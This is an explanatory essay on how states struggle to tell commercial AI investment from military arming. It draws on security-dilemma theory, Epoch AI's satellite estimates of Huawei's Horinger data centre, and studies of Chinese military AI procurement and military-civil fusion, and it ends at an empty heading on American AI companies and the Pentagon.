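# Commercial and Military AI Investment: Why States Struggle to Tell Them Apart

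## Why does it matter whether a rival's investment counts as arming?

Artificial intelligence depends on specialised chips, data centres, models and the people who build them. All of these can serve a business or an army, and private firms pay for most of them. A government may therefore see heavy spending in a rival's AI industry without knowing what it is for. International relations scholars have worried about a version of this problem for decades, because states that misread each other's preparations can end up in arms races or wars that neither side wanted.

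The Chinese technology company Huawei runs a data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. According to *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the research group Epoch AI's public database of AI sites, the centre has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, and should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. It cost roughly $6.4 billion and has about 170 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. Epoch AI's analysts inferred much of this from satellite images. In March 2026 they judged that one building was not yet running at full capacity, because there was no vapour over its cooling towers and a crane still stood over the roof. By May the images showed cars parked in front and coloured smears from the moving fans, so they counted the building as operational.

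A rival government wants to know how much capability such a place gives and what it is for. The satellite pictures reveal a good deal about capability. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that the group's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Horinger, that would mean between about 120 and 240 megawatts, a wide range but precise enough to rank the site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest.

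The pictures show almost nothing about what the site is used for. Epoch AI lists Huawei as the owner of the chips but lists no user or workload. A single site can run many jobs at once for many customers. A bank's fraud checks and an army's image analysis could share a hall, and the rooftop fans would turn the same way for both.

Whether Horinger counts as arming depends on what the pictures don't show. Arming is investment a state makes to improve how it would fare in a war. Building a tank factory is arming, but a firm building a data centre to rent out to shops and banks is not, even if the country's army could use it later. AI chips are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree.

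A government that mistakes a rival's commercial AI investment for arming may arm in response, and so give the rival a reason to start arming. If the rival is already arming and the government doesn't recognize it, the government loses time to respond that it may not get back.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of how such mistakes reinforce themselves. The dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Individuals can usually protect themselves without endangering others, for example by putting bars on their windows. But before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade, whatever Britain intended.

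The problem remains even when states have good intentions, because no authority stands above them to enforce a promise. A state that trusts its neighbour and holds back while that neighbour arms may lose its independence. Jervis adds that even a neighbour satisfied with the status quo may not stay so, since leaders cannot bind their successors.

The dilemma is worse at some times than at others, and he traces the difference to two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to hold one's own. This can be a matter of money: how much must a state spend on defence to cancel each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack? Suppose the answer is 60 cents. One side adds $100 million, the other answers with $60 million, the first replies with $36 million, and the exchange dies away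 after about $250 million in all. If cancelling a dollar took $1.20, every reply would be larger than the one before and the race would have no natural end. (The figures are invented; the reasoning is Jervis's.)

The advantage can also be about timing, that is, whether a state does better to strike or to wait with the forces it already has. In 1914 the continental powers believed that whoever moved first could wreck the other's mobilisation, so all of them felt pressure to move first. The fighting then showed that the defence already had the advantage, because of trenches and machine guns.

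The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Jervis finds mobility a usable test. Forts and fixed guns can keep an invader out but cannot occupy another country, whereas heavy tanks and mobile heavy artillery are most useful to a state that plans to break through someone else's defences. He concedes that many cases have no clear answer. Some interwar diplomats thought the distinction hopeless, and the Spaniard Salvador de Madariaga remarked that it depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Where the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise each other and agree to ban offensive weapons. They also get a warning when another state prepares for war, because it has to acquire those weapons first. This warning depends on the state being unable to disguise the purchase and needing a fair amount of time to complete it, which Jervis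 thought was nearly always the case.

Together the two variables give four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | The most dangerous case. States that want only safety buy the same weapons as aggressors, and striking first pays. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists but is milder, and peaceful states can often all be safe at once. Most periods of history come nearest to this. |
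| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. States must watch each other closely, and they get some warning. | The safest case. Peaceful states have no need of offensive forces, and aggressors reveal themselves by building them. |

Mistaken beliefs about a technology can create danger on their own. Jervis places Europe before 1914 close to the most dangerous of these situations, but he holds that the same decade would have belonged in the safest one if its leaders had understood their weapons.

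His remarks on the milder dilemma, where forces look alike but defence has the advantage, are the most relevant to AI spending. In that situation, a state cannot judge a rival's intentions from the kinds of weapons the rival buys, but the level of the rival's arms spending is still important evidence. That evidence can mislead, because a state that spends heavily may be frightened rather than aggressive, and treating it as an aggressor can cause the conflict everyone feared. To use this evidence, an observer must also know which spending is arms spending. The $6.4 billion at Horinger may include no arms spending, some, or a good deal.

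### From "offensive or defensive?" to "military or civilian?"

Jervis's 1978 argument mostly concerns obvious weapons, but railways are an exception. He quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about rival British and Russian lines near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer thought a British railway to Seistan would give Britain a defensive advantage, while a Russian railway there would give Russia an offensive one. He did not consider the possibility that neither country would build. Jervis also observes that transport links alarm other states more when they have no commercial value, because then a state can want them only for military reasons. Conversely, a line with plenty of freight to carry is less alarming, and an observer learns less from seeing it built.

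In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe made this a general question. They kept the older theory's idea that technology affects how much states can learn about one another, but objected that the theory did not cover technologies that blur the line between the army and the economy. So they redefined distinguishability as how easily an observer can tell whether a state is pursuing a technology for military or civilian ends. A battleship does not look like a cargo vessel, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Distinguishability depends on several attributes of a technology, including its physical size and how quickly it can be converted between military and civilian use. Their immediate concern was arms control, where governments want to limit weapons without giving up the civilian uses of the same equipment.

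Whether an investment is military or civilian is a newer question than whether a weapon is offensive or defensive, and the two are separate. An air-defence radar is plainly military. It is also defensive on the older account, which puts systems that warn of an attack in the same class as forts. A country that builds a chain of such radars is plainly arming, but its neighbours may have little to fear from it. Air defences can also support an attack, and Jervis notes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover the battlefield. That makes it harder to tell whether the equipment is for attack or defence, but everyone involved knew it belonged to an army.

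Conversely, a technology with a peaceful purpose can have a capability that an attacker would want. Vaynman and Volpe point out that a net for clearing debris out of orbit closely resembles a weapon for taking down satellites.

A foreign government that learned the Chinese army was using Horinger would still not know what for. The army might be using the machines to help spot incoming missiles or to choose targets. If the government learned instead that only private firms were using the site, it would not know what the army could do with the same machines in a war.

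### Uncertainty about amount, purpose and future use

Officials who complain that they do not know what a rival is doing with AI may mean any of several things, and later arguments depend on which one they mean.

States may not know how much computing power a rival has. The uncertainty for a single site is the error range around an estimate, while for a whole country it also includes the sites that nobody has found. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 44% of the world's AI computing power, across 86 sites, and small data centres are the hardest to find. More satellite pictures, permits and company filings would reduce this uncertainty.

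States may know how much a rival has invested but doubt what the investment is for. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 offers an example. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, and that a drone landing nearby apparently damaged a third in Bahrain soon afterwards. Everyone knew where these buildings were and who owned them. Yet according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Iran's Revolutionary Guard told state media that the attacks were meant to identify the facilities' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The Guard had a strong incentive to make an attack on a civilian target look justified, so its account is weak evidence of its motives.

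Iran appealed to a real doubt about whether the data centres it hit served the military. An expert interviewed in Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026) thought the centre was very likely purely civilian, but said it was very difficult to know what military activities, if any, the centres served. There is some reason for suspicion, since Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new* (2026) reports that Pentagon networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. That does not show that any military work took place in the buildings Iran hit.

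Counting chips does not help with this kind of doubt. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts such a count, but it argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information. As a remedy, it suggests some form of "know your customer" rule, which would require sellers to establish who their buyers are.

Finally, a rival may be unsure how a data centre will be used in the future. Customer records would not settle this, because even an honest manager at Horinger with every contract on the desk could not say what the machines will be running in 2030. Governments and their aims change, and civilian capacity can be converted into usable military capability. Vaynman and Volpe stress the speed of conversion, because the faster it happens, the less time others have to notice. They also describe an argument in the literature that when nobody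 can foresee what a technology will be good for, states may prefer arming to restraint as a hedge against a breakthrough by the other side. A rival can therefore still fear a data centre after correctly judging its size and that it serves only civilians today.

Fast conversion also reduces the warning that made two of the four situations tolerable, because a state that already owns the machines for good commercial reasons has less to buy before it can use them for war.

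Two opposed claims about commercial AI investment start from these facts. One is that it makes it easier for a state to arm without a rival observing it at the time, which is called hidden arming. Businesses provide commercial cover, meaning civilian activity that would look the same from outside whether or not it included military work. A state can use that cover to do what Vaynman and Volpe call cheating "in plain sight". On this view, the usual theory of arming still applies, but more arming goes unseen.

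The other claim is that the usual theory stops applying. That theory centres on the arming model, a formal model in which states choose how much to arm before they bargain or fight. Arming is costly, and rivals often can't see it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model states as spending part of their resources on arms that are useful only for winning a war. A data centre that a private firm builds, and that pays for itself with civilian customers, fits that description badly. On this view, there may be no separate decision to arm that a rival could fail to notice.

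## What makes AI hard to classify as civilian or military?

Both claims assume that a rival cannot easily tell commercial AI work from military AI work. How true that is depends on what the rival is looking at. Most AI investment falls somewhere between chips, which reveal almost nothing about how the buyer will use them, and a program that sends target coordinates to an artillery battery, which is plainly military.

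### Four attributes of distinguishability

Vaynman and Volpe use four attributes to judge how distinguishable a technology is. They trace the concept to a 2019 article by Volpe on how 3D printing might affect the security dilemma around nuclear programmes.

One attribute is the technology's physical characteristics, such as size and shape. For example, some biological agents with both peaceful and military uses are microscopic.

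A technology's development pathway, the equipment and steps a state needs to make it, also matters. If the civilian and military versions come from the same machines and methods, a state can get a long way towards the military version while claiming to want the civilian one, but switching is expensive if the methods diverge early.

A third attribute is the deployment pattern, or where and how a state bases and operates what it has built. The last is how quickly a state can convert civilian technology to military use.

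These attributes also affect how much a disguise reduces military performance. A metal warship could once be disguised as a merchant vessel, but the changes made it a worse warship.

Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish on all four. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and civilian and weapons programmes follow the same path until the final step of building a weapon. A state can also make a weapons programme look peaceful from the outside. The more nuclear material a country has made, the faster it could build a bomb. A senior US official observed in 1967 that governments could often locate another country's nuclear facilities on their own, but could rarely establish what went on inside without an inspection. Someone studying satellite pictures of Horinger has much the same difficulty telling what goes on inside.

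The attributes sometimes conflict. A technology can be easy to recognise by its shape but quick to convert. When this happens, Vaynman and Volpe weigh the attributes by their importance in the particular case, which leaves much to the analyst's judgement.

### Rockets became easier to tell apart, and spacecraft harder

How easily a technology's civilian and military uses can be told apart can change within a decade or so. A rocket that puts a satellite into orbit is closely related to a missile that carries a warhead to another continent, and in the early 1960s the Soviet versions were nearly identical. In a 1962 estimate, US intelligence agencies wrote that they had identified the main Soviet space facilities, but that the space programme and the military used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans knew where the rockets were but could not tell which were weapons. When they proposed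 a freeze on missiles in 1964, they wanted inspectors at space sites as well as missile sites. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

Over the following years the designs diverged. Space launchers grew larger to lift heavier payloads, kept their liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites surrounded by a lot of support equipment. Missiles moved into hardened underground silos. By 1971 US agencies could easily tell the two apart, and Washington stopped demanding inspections in that decade's arms talks.

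Some scholars credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the satellites made agreements easier to check, but argue that the rockets themselves had changed. They cite the 1971 estimate, which attributed the difference to the separate boosters and launch facilities that the Soviets needed for more complicated space missions. The cameras and the rockets changed over the same period, so we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed. Still, a sharper photograph would not have revealed the purpose of a booster that served both programmes.

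By contrast, military and civilian spacecraft became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s, military and scientific satellites looked and behaved differently in orbit. A 1966 US report on possible Soviet "bombs in orbit" concluded that such a programme would be extremely difficult to hide. During the 1970s, satellites took on more jobs along similar orbits, and the United States and the Soviet Union turned to space stations and vehicles that could manoeuvre and dock. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and might need no new equipment to do so.

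Even the US Space Shuttle raised doubts about whether it was civilian or military. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators frequently asked to put the Shuttle on the list of banned systems, although it had yet to fly. The Americans regarded it as civilian and refused, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that the United States would not use it against satellites.

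A calculation of what a vehicle could do is poor evidence of what its owners intend to do with it, as one of the wilder Soviet fears shows. According to The Space Review's *Target Moscow*, the Soviets took seriously the prospect of a Shuttle dropping a nuclear weapon on their capital. Day's *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle* calls this a myth and traces it to a March 1976 report by two researchers, Sikharulidze and Okhotsimsky. They concluded that a Shuttle launched from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California could "dive" in its orbit over Moscow and release a bomb. The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* invokes the saying that to a man with a hammer every job looks like a nail, and points out that both men were mathematicians rather than intelligence analysts.

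The suspicion lasted at least until the first flight in April 1981, when, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US space shuttle mission unsettles Moscow* reported, Soviet television and *Pravda* both carried commentary stressing the programme's "military" nature. (Soviet state media would have had reason to say so whether or not officials believed it.)

US analysts were soon puzzling over Buran, a Soviet shuttle. Satellite pictures from December 1984 showed two orbiters at a Soviet airfield, one of which was not a real flight vehicle. The analysts could tell that the effort was extensive and expensive, but they had little information about why the Soviets had begun it, according to The Space Review.

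### What an outsider can see as developers build and use a model

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applies distinguishability to foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Hickey wrote the paper while at OpenAI, which makes such models. Like Vaynman and Volpe, he asks whether a use is civilian or military rather than offensive or defensive, because the older offensive-defensive question is hard to answer for something like computing power. The civilian-military question gets easier or harder to answer as a model moves through four stages: inputs, capabilities, use cases and deployment. The stages overlap in practice because developers keep adjusting a model after release.

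The inputs to an AI model are data, algorithms and computing power. Hickey considers computing power the easiest of these to classify, but still rates its distinguishability as only low to medium. An observer has to work out how much of it a country has, whether it is for foundation models, whether it is training new models or running existing ones, and whether the work is civilian or military. Physical clues can help with the first three questions, but not the last. When Hickey wrote, only the Dutch company ASML made the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it had few customers. Training a leading model also takes a great deal of electricity and cooling water, and gives off heat that sensors might detect.

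Data can reveal more, depending on which data the observer sees. Developers first train a model on a vast, general collection, much of it from the internet, and then often fine-tune it on a smaller set chosen for a particular job. Hickey gives the example of a general object-recognition model, which could learn to spot an adversary's moving missiles if fine-tuned on the right satellite and sensor data. The smaller dataset would reveal a lot, but armies do not publish such datasets. Fine-tuning also takes fewer resources than the original training, so there is less activity to notice.

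Algorithms are the hardest input to identify as civilian or military. Hickey counts a model's weights, the numbers set during training, as part of this input. The weights fit into relatively small files that someone could copy or move unnoticed.

**Capabilities.** Anyone with access to a finished model can test how well it performs tasks, but the results don't show who will use it or for what. Skill at long-term planning is useful to both companies and militaries, and a model that helps doctors diagnose patients might also help medics triage wounded soldiers. Hickey argues that this makes models harder to classify as they become more general, however good the observer's information is.

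Information about what AI models can do is also poor. Developers often test civilian models in public, while armed forces usually test theirs in secret. An analyst can describe a missile by its location and range, but there is no similar summary of a model's abilities. Even its developers may be unable to predict how much the next version will improve at a particular kind of task.

In a use case, the model becomes part of a larger system with data feeds, an interface and sometimes a weapon. Whether that system is civilian or military depends on who uses it. Hickey rates civilian and military software as moderately distinguishable, and hardware as highly distinguishable. A chatbot that answers customers' complaints may look the same from outside as one that spreads wartime propaganda. Military hardware is more specialised, and outsiders can watch it being tested and deployed.

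Hardware also limits what better software can do. The American Aegis system defends against short- and medium-range missiles. A more general model might learn to predict the path of a longer-range missile, but Aegis would probably need different equipment to shoot one down. Building that equipment takes several steps, which another state might observe. Cyber operations don't have this hardware limit, and the victim may learn of one only after it has happened.

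AI may also change the observer's abilities. It makes false text, images and sound cheaper to produce, but it also helps analysts find the important details in large volumes of satellite and sensor data. Hickey does not settle which effect will be larger.

**Deployment.** How closely military models resemble commercial ones depends on the task. A drone has to navigate using only the computing power it can carry, so its model is unlike an office assistant that runs in a distant data centre. Military planning and weapons research do not have those constraints, so armies and businesses might use the same model.

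Hickey expresses the link as a ratio, dividing the gain in military capability by the gain in civilian capability. If, hypothetically, a 10% improvement in civilian models raised military capability by 1%, the ratio would be 0.1. The closer the ratio is to 1, the harder it is to separate civilian from military development. Hickey judged the ratio to be low in July 2024 because models were not reliable enough for many military settings, but AI has advanced a good deal since then.

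The two percentages have no common scale, so the ratio is more useful as an idea than as a measurement. If civilian progress carried over fully to military uses, a rival could estimate a country's potential military AI fairly well by testing its commercial models, but would still not know whether the country meant to use that potential.

### From the chip to the targeting system

Vaynman and Volpe leave components such as microprocessors out of their comparison of weapons because a chip cannot be a weapon by itself, but they expect most of what they left out to be hard to distinguish. Their four attributes can still help classify a chip and the things people build from it. The table applies these attributes to four items, based largely on Hickey's account. This is an inference that neither work tested.

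| | Physical characteristics | Development pathway | Deployment pattern | Speed of conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI chip** | The same for both uses, except for some tougher chips made for the field | The same designs and factories | Data centres of every kind | Very fast: the chip runs a different program |
| **Data centre** | Size and power show from above, but the work does not | The same buildings, chips and cooling | A site on a military base is a clue; rented space in a commercial site is not | Fast, if the army already has the software |
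| **General-purpose model** | A computer file | The same until fine-tuning | One model can serve civilian and military users | Fast for desk work, slower for combat |
| **Targeting system built on that model** | Ordinary-looking software, joined to military sensors and weapons | Needs military data and trials | With armed forces | Already military |

Chips used on the battlefield are a partial exception. Battlefield equipment has to be durable, secure and reliable, often more than it has to be fast, so a chip in a missile may differ from one in a server. But an army can use ordinary commercial chips to sift surveillance pictures or design weapons, because that work can be done far from the fighting.

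Overhead images of a data centre, such as those of Horinger, mainly show its scale. The deployment pattern could help identify military use if an army built its own fenced centre, but when an army rents computing from a commercial provider, there is no separate military site to photograph.

With a general-purpose model, observers cannot see even the scale. Vaynman and Volpe predict that military AI will probably look the same as civilian AI, with any sign of its use hidden in the source code. They make this prediction in their conclusion and did not test it as they tested their claims about rockets and spacecraft.

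The targeting system is different because of the work that goes into it. Suppose engineers start with a general model that can find vehicles in photographs. They fine-tune it on drone footage in which soldiers have marked enemy launchers, connect it to live military sensors and send its results to the crews who fire the weapons. Then they test the system on a range and train the crews to use it. A retailer counting delivery vans could start with the same model but would have no reason to take those later steps, so an inspector with full access would have little doubt about the targeting system's purpose.

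A rival government may see the trials and the vehicles that carry the equipment, but it may not be able to see the software. It might be sure that the system is military without knowing how many units have it or how well it works. So as AI gets closer to the weapon, its purpose becomes clearer, but the rival may remain just as unsure how much capability it provides.

### Are civilian and military AI research inseparable?

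Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that civilian and military AI research and development are "completely inseparable" because both use the same models, training techniques and hardware. He concludes that no one could restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI. The paper is preliminary and asserts that the two are inseparable without testing the claim.

Dasdan contrasts AI with nuclear technology, which he considers partly separable because civilian power uses low-enriched uranium while bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Vaynman and Volpe, however, treat nuclear technology as a model case of civilian and military uses being hard to distinguish. Both descriptions are fair, because the enrichment level is a clear sign of purpose, but outsiders generally need inspectors in the plant to check it. Military use of AI might also leave clear signs that outsiders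 cannot see.

Training data is the most likely place to find signs that an AI system is meant for military use. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that AI is distinguished from ordinary computing by its data, not by any special hardware or software. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's models, do badly on tasks unlike anything in their training data, so AI companies have worked with armed forces to fine-tune commercial models on military data. A collection of labelled battlefield footage, or of radar returns from enemy aircraft, would be hard to explain as preparation for a civilian product.

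However, this sign is not always present. Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that commercial models already contain personal information that is useful for surveillance and targeting. Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, which its forces have used in Gaza, are not foundation models, but they also depend on personal information. A military system can therefore draw on data first collected for advertising or search. Purely commercial output might also be useful to militaries. One proposal was to use images generated by OpenAI's DALL-E to help Pentagon computers recognise battlefield conditions. An outsider who saw only the image generator would have no reason to connect it with targeting.

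The need for secrecy can also make military AI easier to identify. An official responsible for AI at the US Defense Department warned that typing information into a publicly accessible AI tool amounted to releasing it to the public. An army that wants a model to work with secrets therefore has good reason to run it on a classified network, cut off from ordinary customers. The US Navy's chief information officer advised against using commercial models in operations at all because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities". Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that armed forces may have to keep their AI entirely separate from commercial foundation models. That would also make military systems easier to distinguish, much as moving missiles into silos did. But officials may decide that commercial models have become safe enough to use, in which case military and commercial AI would remain hard to tell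 apart.

A classified network shows a rival that the armed forces are a customer, but its secrecy hides what they run on it, which could be payroll or target selection.

Weapons trials can show that an army is trying to turn an AI model into a usable capability. They are harder to hide when they involve aircraft, vehicles or missiles than when they involve only software, which can be tested indoors. The need for trials also counts against Dasdan's claim that every civilian advance "immediately" enhances military capability, because conversion takes time and money.

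His claim is strongest for basic research. Hickey likewise thinks research is among the areas where civilian and military models are most likely to be alike, because a better general method of analysis helps almost everyone. A laboratory that finds a cheaper way to train models may not know whether a hospital or an air force will benefit most. The claim is much weaker for a finished targeting system, which has military data, a secure network and a record of trials. But a rival would need a spy, a leak or an inspector to find most of this evidence, because it is in contracts, datasets and computer logs.

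## How do private firms and government policies add to the doubt?

A rival that cannot read the contracts and computer logs at a data centre can still find out who owns it and which government the owner answers to. Officials rely heavily on this information. Kot (2025) argues in the Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* that how easily states can tell commercial from military AI investment therefore depends on the country as well as the technology.

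Kot builds on Hickey's account of AI models, but objects that technical features cannot explain why the same equipment causes alarm when one country has it and not when another does. The United States, for example, worries much less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's technological rise. Kot explains such differences by two features of a country. The first is how far private firms are subordinate to the state, since a subordinate firm will struggle to refuse if officials want its technology for the army. The second is civil-military integration, or how closely the civilian and defence industries are joined. Where they share factories, staff and methods, a civilian advance may well reach the armed forces without anyone ordering it.

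Taiwan is a weak example, though. American officials do not expect to fight Taiwan, so they would have little reason to fear its chip industry even if the army ran it. Kot's own history suggests that states worry about telling civilian from military buyers only when they see each other as hostile. In the 1980s Washington let China buy torpedoes and artillery-locating radar because both governments opposed the Soviet Union. The Americans knew they were strengthening the Chinese military, so they had no need to make the distinction. It became pressing only when relations worsened around 1990.

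### Signs that make a company or a country suspect

Kot turns the two features into indicators that an outsider could check, some for single companies and some for whole countries.

| | Ties to the armed forces | Ties to the state |
|---|---|---|
| **Company** | Revenue from defence customers; joint projects with military-linked bodies; executives with military pasts; membership of defence research groups; military-linked shareholders | State ownership; party organisations inside the firm; state influence over board seats; subsidies and cheap loans; executives who have held government posts |
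| **Country** | A national strategy for joining the two industries, and a body to run it; rules that help the army buy civilian technology; military firms or technology moving into civilian markets | State planning and industrial policy; state shareholders across the economy; laws that oblige firms to support the state's aims; agencies strong enough to interfere in business deals |

State ownership and military work need not go together, since a state-owned company can make only consumer goods and a private contractor can make only weapons.

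Huawei's military ties would make an analyst who used this list suspicious of the company's Horinger data centre before seeing any photographs of it, although those ties do not show that the army runs anything there. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, came to Shenzhen with the Chinese army's engineering corps, and the company has since become an important supplier of telecommunications equipment to the armed forces.

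Kot acknowledges that he found no agreed way to measure civil-military integration, so he drew his indicators from defence industry practice and his own study of China. He relied mainly on English-language sources because he wanted to know how Americans saw China. His list is therefore better evidence of what makes Washington suspicious than of what Chinese firms do.

American observers have also made the opposite mistake in the past, underestimating the ties between Chinese business and the state. When former US president George H. W. Bush visited China in 1998, he asked Premier Zhu Rongji how privatisation was going. Zhu tried to explain that China was turning state assets into corporations without privatising them. Bush reportedly replied that "we know what's going on". Many Westerners assumed that China was becoming an ordinary market economy, and Kot argues that this is why Xi Jinping's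 later policies surprised them so much.

Under Xi, private firms have found it harder to claim independence. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and firms have very few legal ways to resist. In 2018 the government told all domestically listed companies to set up Communist Party cells. State bodies have also bought "golden shares", stakes of about 1% that bring unusual influence, in subsidiaries of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. One stake let China's internet regulator put an official on the board of ByteDance's main Chinese company, reportedly with a veto over what its video app could show.

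As US secretary of state, Antony Blinken said that China had "really no distinction between private companies and the state". Some scholars disagree and think the Communist Party has changed how firms talk more than how they operate. Kot answers that even the appearance of party influence makes foreign governments suspicious. He is probably right, but those governments could still be wrong about most of the firms they suspect.

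### Military-civil fusion

China's leaders tried to combine civilian and military industry long before the current policy. In 1956 Mao Zedong wanted production equipment that could serve civilian needs in peacetime and military needs in war. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping's government pushed defence factories into consumer markets, and by the end of the 1990s more than 80% of the defence sector's annual output was civilian.

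This left China with companies that had military origins but looked commercial. One is China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned conglomerate that makes military electronics. In 2005 its 54th Research Institute set up a joint venture with Harris, an American defence contractor. The venture reportedly made communications equipment, some of it military-grade, for Chinese and Russian users.

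Meanwhile, the Chinese military began to want technology that its own suppliers could not make. The 1991 Gulf War convinced its commanders that information technology would decide future wars, and by the 2000s China's civilian firms were more inventive than its defence industry. In 2005 the government formally allowed private companies to compete for defence research and manufacturing contracts. Hu Jintao, then China's leader, called for "military-civil fusion with Chinese characteristics" at a party congress in 2007.

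Xi made the idea much more prominent. Military-civil fusion became a national strategy in March 2016, after the Politburo approved a document on developing the economy and national defence together. In January 2017 the government created a central commission to direct it. A national AI plan released that year called for technology to move both ways between military and civilian users.

Since the late 2010s, Chinese officials have begun to speak of an "integrated national strategic system" instead of "military-civil fusion". The system, which the same commission oversees, is meant to align civilian, security and military institutions and pool their resources. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) observe that Beijing now uses the older phrase less in public. They do not know why, but they think Beijing's goals for the defence sector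 are unchanged.

A strategy like this casts suspicion on every Chinese technology firm, because the government has announced that it wants civilian technology for the military. But the strategy is much weaker evidence that the firms are supplying any. Kot warns that a government may launch a national campaign to join two industries because they are still largely separate.

### What the Chinese military buys, and from whom

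Purchasing records are a better guide to what firms do. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined more than 66,000 records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. It found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment and identified 273 suppliers. According to Kot, 60.8% of those suppliers were private technology companies, most of them small and recently founded. AI made up only about 1.9% of the military's public contracts between April and November 2020.

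McFaul and colleagues, also at CSET, repeated the exercise for 2023 and 2024 with a larger collection. They used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the military had awarded, and checked some of the results by hand. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. The researchers looked up the 338 that had won two or more and sorted them into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning firms that report no state ownership.

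These vendors, which look private, made up 243 of the 338 organisations and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But their contracts were worth only $100.8 million, about a quarter of the recorded total for all 338 organisations. State-owned companies won $242.9 million and research institutions $43.4 million.

The 54th Research Institute, Harris's old partner, was among the winners, with seven contracts.

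It is unclear how private the vendors are. The researchers relied on what companies said about themselves and expect that many have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, for example, counts as a nontraditional vendor. It sold the Chinese military a medium-sized combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company not owned by the state supplying a complete weapon system. But its founder had been a senior engineer at a state-owned aircraft design institute, and two regional governments have put large sums into the company. It would score as suspect on several of Kot's indicators, but a foreign customer who checked only for state ownership would miss all of them.

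Universities raise a similar problem. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, publishes a tracker that rates Chinese universities by their links to the military. The tracker rates East China Normal University as low risk, but the university won five of these contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

The records also omit classified purchases, are incomplete for the early months of 2023, and give no price in more than a quarter of notices. McFaul and colleagues therefore do not claim that their collection represents everything the military buys. The two studies also chose and classified suppliers differently, so the difference between 60.8% private suppliers in the earlier study and more than 70% nontraditional vendors in the later one does not show a trend.

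Requests for proposals give some idea of what the Chinese military wants. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examine thousands that it published in 2023 and 2024, concentrating on areas such as command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. A request shows that somebody in the armed forces wants a capability, but not that any firm has delivered it.

An observer who learns that most military AI suppliers are private cannot conclude that a typical private AI firm supplies the military. Kot reports an official Chinese figure that less than 3.5% of the relevant civilian enterprises took part in military development and production in 2016. Fusion became a national strategy that year, so the share may well have grown since. But even an unchanged share would not contradict the contract studies, because it measures how many civilian firms work for the military,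 not how many military suppliers are civilian. If China had, hypothetically, 10,000 relevant civilian firms and 350 of them (3.5%) sold to the military, those 350 could make up most of the military's AI suppliers while the other 9,650 did no military work.

Researchers also disagree about how much of this is due to the fusion policy. McFaul and colleagues say the contracts may be a sign that Beijing's efforts are working, but they doubt that their data can prove it. Two-thirds of the vendors started after 2010, when Beijing was urging private firms to enter defence and China's technology industry was growing quickly anyway. Firms outside state ownership won about 61% of the contracts for which they appear as bidders, compared with 63% for state-owned companies. These similar rates suggest real competition, although each notice names only the three most competitive bidders. State-owned companies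 are still largely protected from competition for major weapon systems.

Defense One (2025) drew a much bolder conclusion from the same study. It noted that the Pentagon has spent years trying to buy more from start-ups, but said that China's reason for doing so was "very different". Because most of the Chinese vendors and research institutions were not under US sanctions, it concluded that China was tricking foreign consumers into helping its military. That does not follow, because Washington decides whom to sanction, and a firm's absence from the list does not prove that it has hidden anything. The Chinese military had also published the contracts itself. Some of these firms may well mislead their foreign customers, but a government may buy AI from young companies simply because it wants good AI.

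### American AI companies and the Pentagon

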